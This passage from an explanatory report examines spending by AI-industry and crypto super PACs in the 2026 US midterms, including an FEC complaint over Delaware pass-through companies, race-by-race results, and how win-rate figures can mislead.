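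The networks may have had reasons other than retreat to spend little in the general election. In a safe district, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. A group that wants allies in both parties also has a reason to avoid the races that decide which party has a majority, since the winners might resent its involvement. The better evidence of retreat is that Leading the Future had threatened politicians across the country but spent nothing comparable against anyone in the general election.

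### The Delaware companies

Sledge also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. American Mission reported paying $17.4 million to one called Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big reported paying $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, for work ranging from making to placing advertisements.

On May 5, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC about super PACs funded by the AI industry. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes two companies as shells that hide how the super PACs spend their money. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), both companies registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centers as their addresses. Shanna Ports, a lawyer for the Campaign Legal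 Center, suggested that the real vendors may not have wanted anyone to know they worked for AI super PACs.

The super PACs separately report which candidates they supported, but the arrangement hides the names of the consultants and advertising firms. Those names matter because a consultant who works for both a candidate and a super PAC could help them coordinate illegally, though the complaint is about disclosure rather than coordination.

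Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal. In late October the FEC didn't have enough members to act on complaints, so nobody had ruled on whether they were.

### Results by race

After the election, many reports said that crypto and AI super PACs had spent $250 million and mostly lost. In the most careful account, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (November 13), White (2026) found that in races where the money could have made a difference, most of it backed losing candidates.

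Crypto super PACs spent about $170 million of the $250 million total, and AI super PACs spent $79 million, less than a third. The most expensive defeat, in Ohio's Senate race, cost crypto groups $64 million. That race was not a loss for AI money, since groups skeptical of AI spent more against the loser, Jon Husted, than against any other candidate, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

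The table includes only AI money. Most of the amounts come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), a provisional list from the day after the election. The South Carolina figure comes from Stan.

| Race | AI money | Source of the money | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | Graham lost |
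| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Public First | Marques lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Leading the Future | Buckhout lost |
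| North Carolina 1st District | $612,000 against Buckhout | Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Public First | Ricketts won |

The conservative group Alliance for a Better Future spent $171,000 on the losing Republican in Iowa's Senate race and $81,000 on Roger Marshall, who lost in Kansas. Its Kansas advertisement promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit.

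The largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina. Graham had taken her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July, and said in an August debate, "We need to build data centers." Her opponent, Annie Andrews, built a website called DataCenterDarline.com. A New York Times/Siena poll published on October 28 showed the two tied at 48 percent. Graham lost the seat, but part of the $4.8 million went to her primary runoff, which she won, so the money may have helped her get the nomination.

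Public First's side won in Colorado, where Democrat Manny Rutinel beat Evans. As a state legislator, Rutinel had sponsored the nation's first comprehensive AI bill. He also received $977,000 in primary support from You Can Push Back, which is funded by crypto billionaire Chris Larsen but focuses mainly on AI regulation.

In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan. Marques, backed by the network that wants safeguards, and Graham, backed by the one that wants light rules, both lost in a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere. A candidate's party seems to have mattered more in these races than which AI donors supported them.

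### How to lose close races and still win 92 percent

The networks described their results more favorably. In July, Public First said that every candidate it had backed in 11 races had won except Bores. After the election it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," without dwelling on its own losing candidates. In a statement to Axios (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), Leading the Future had defined success as building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions," which a group can do entirely from safe seats.

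Fairshake, the largest crypto network, gave the clearest example of a flattering win rate when it said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White found that Fairshake's candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million had gone to losing campaigns.

An AI super PAC could report a high win rate even if it lost most of the close races it spent money on. Suppose it spends $50,000 supporting each of 90 candidates who are sure to win, and $2 million supporting each of 10 candidates in close races. If all 90 favorites win and 8 of the other 10 candidates lose, its win rate is 92 percent.

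| | Races | Won | Win rate | Money spent | Money on losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe seats | 90 | 90 | 100% | $4.5 million | $0 |
| Close races | 10 | 2 | 20% | $20 million | $16 million |
| Total | 100 | 92 | 92% | $24.5 million | $16 million |

The super PAC won 92 percent of its races but spent 65 percent of its money on the eight candidates who lost. Neither figure measures how many votes the money changed. The 90 winners were favorites who would have won anyway, and some of the losers might have lost by more without the help.

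The small donations can still be useful to the donor, because members of Congress who win easily may remember who helped them, and their votes on AI bills count as much as those of members who barely won.

### Whether the money backfired

The activists Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro argued in *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times, that the spending hurt the industry. That would be true only if candidates did worse with AI money than they would have without it. Their defeats alone can't show this, because super PACs spend the most on candidates in danger of losing. If $4.8 million cut Graham's losing margin from four points to two, for example, the money helped her even though she lost.

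South Carolina offers some evidence that the money hurt Graham. A group supporting Senate Democrats ran an advertisement saying that "data centers are bankrolling her campaign," an attack that Leading the Future's spending made possible. But Graham had also publicly called for more data centers, so Andrews could have used the nickname anyway. A fair test would compare Graham with similar Republicans who took the same positions but had no AI money, and no such comparison seems to exist.

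The super PACs' spending may also influence politicians they never targeted. A state legislator who read about the $8 million campaign against Bores might have dropped an AI bill, and this wouldn't show up in election results. The crypto industry's experience makes this plausible. After Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, Congress passed a major crypto law, according to the CNBC report. But President Trump also supported crypto, so the law might have passed without Fairshake's money.

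The elections probably made lawmakers less afraid of AI super PACs. White argued that crypto groups' power in Congress depends on lawmakers' fear of them, and that the groups' losses had reduced that fear. Calvin made a similar claim about Leading the Future after the New York primary. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his June race for the state Senate after campaigning against AI super PAC money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

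But Fiefia and Lasher spoke up, and reporters can't easily count the politicians who stayed quiet. The threat to a legislator considering an AI bill has also become more complicated. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million, but the New York primary showed that a rival network may spend even more to defend a candidate the group targets.
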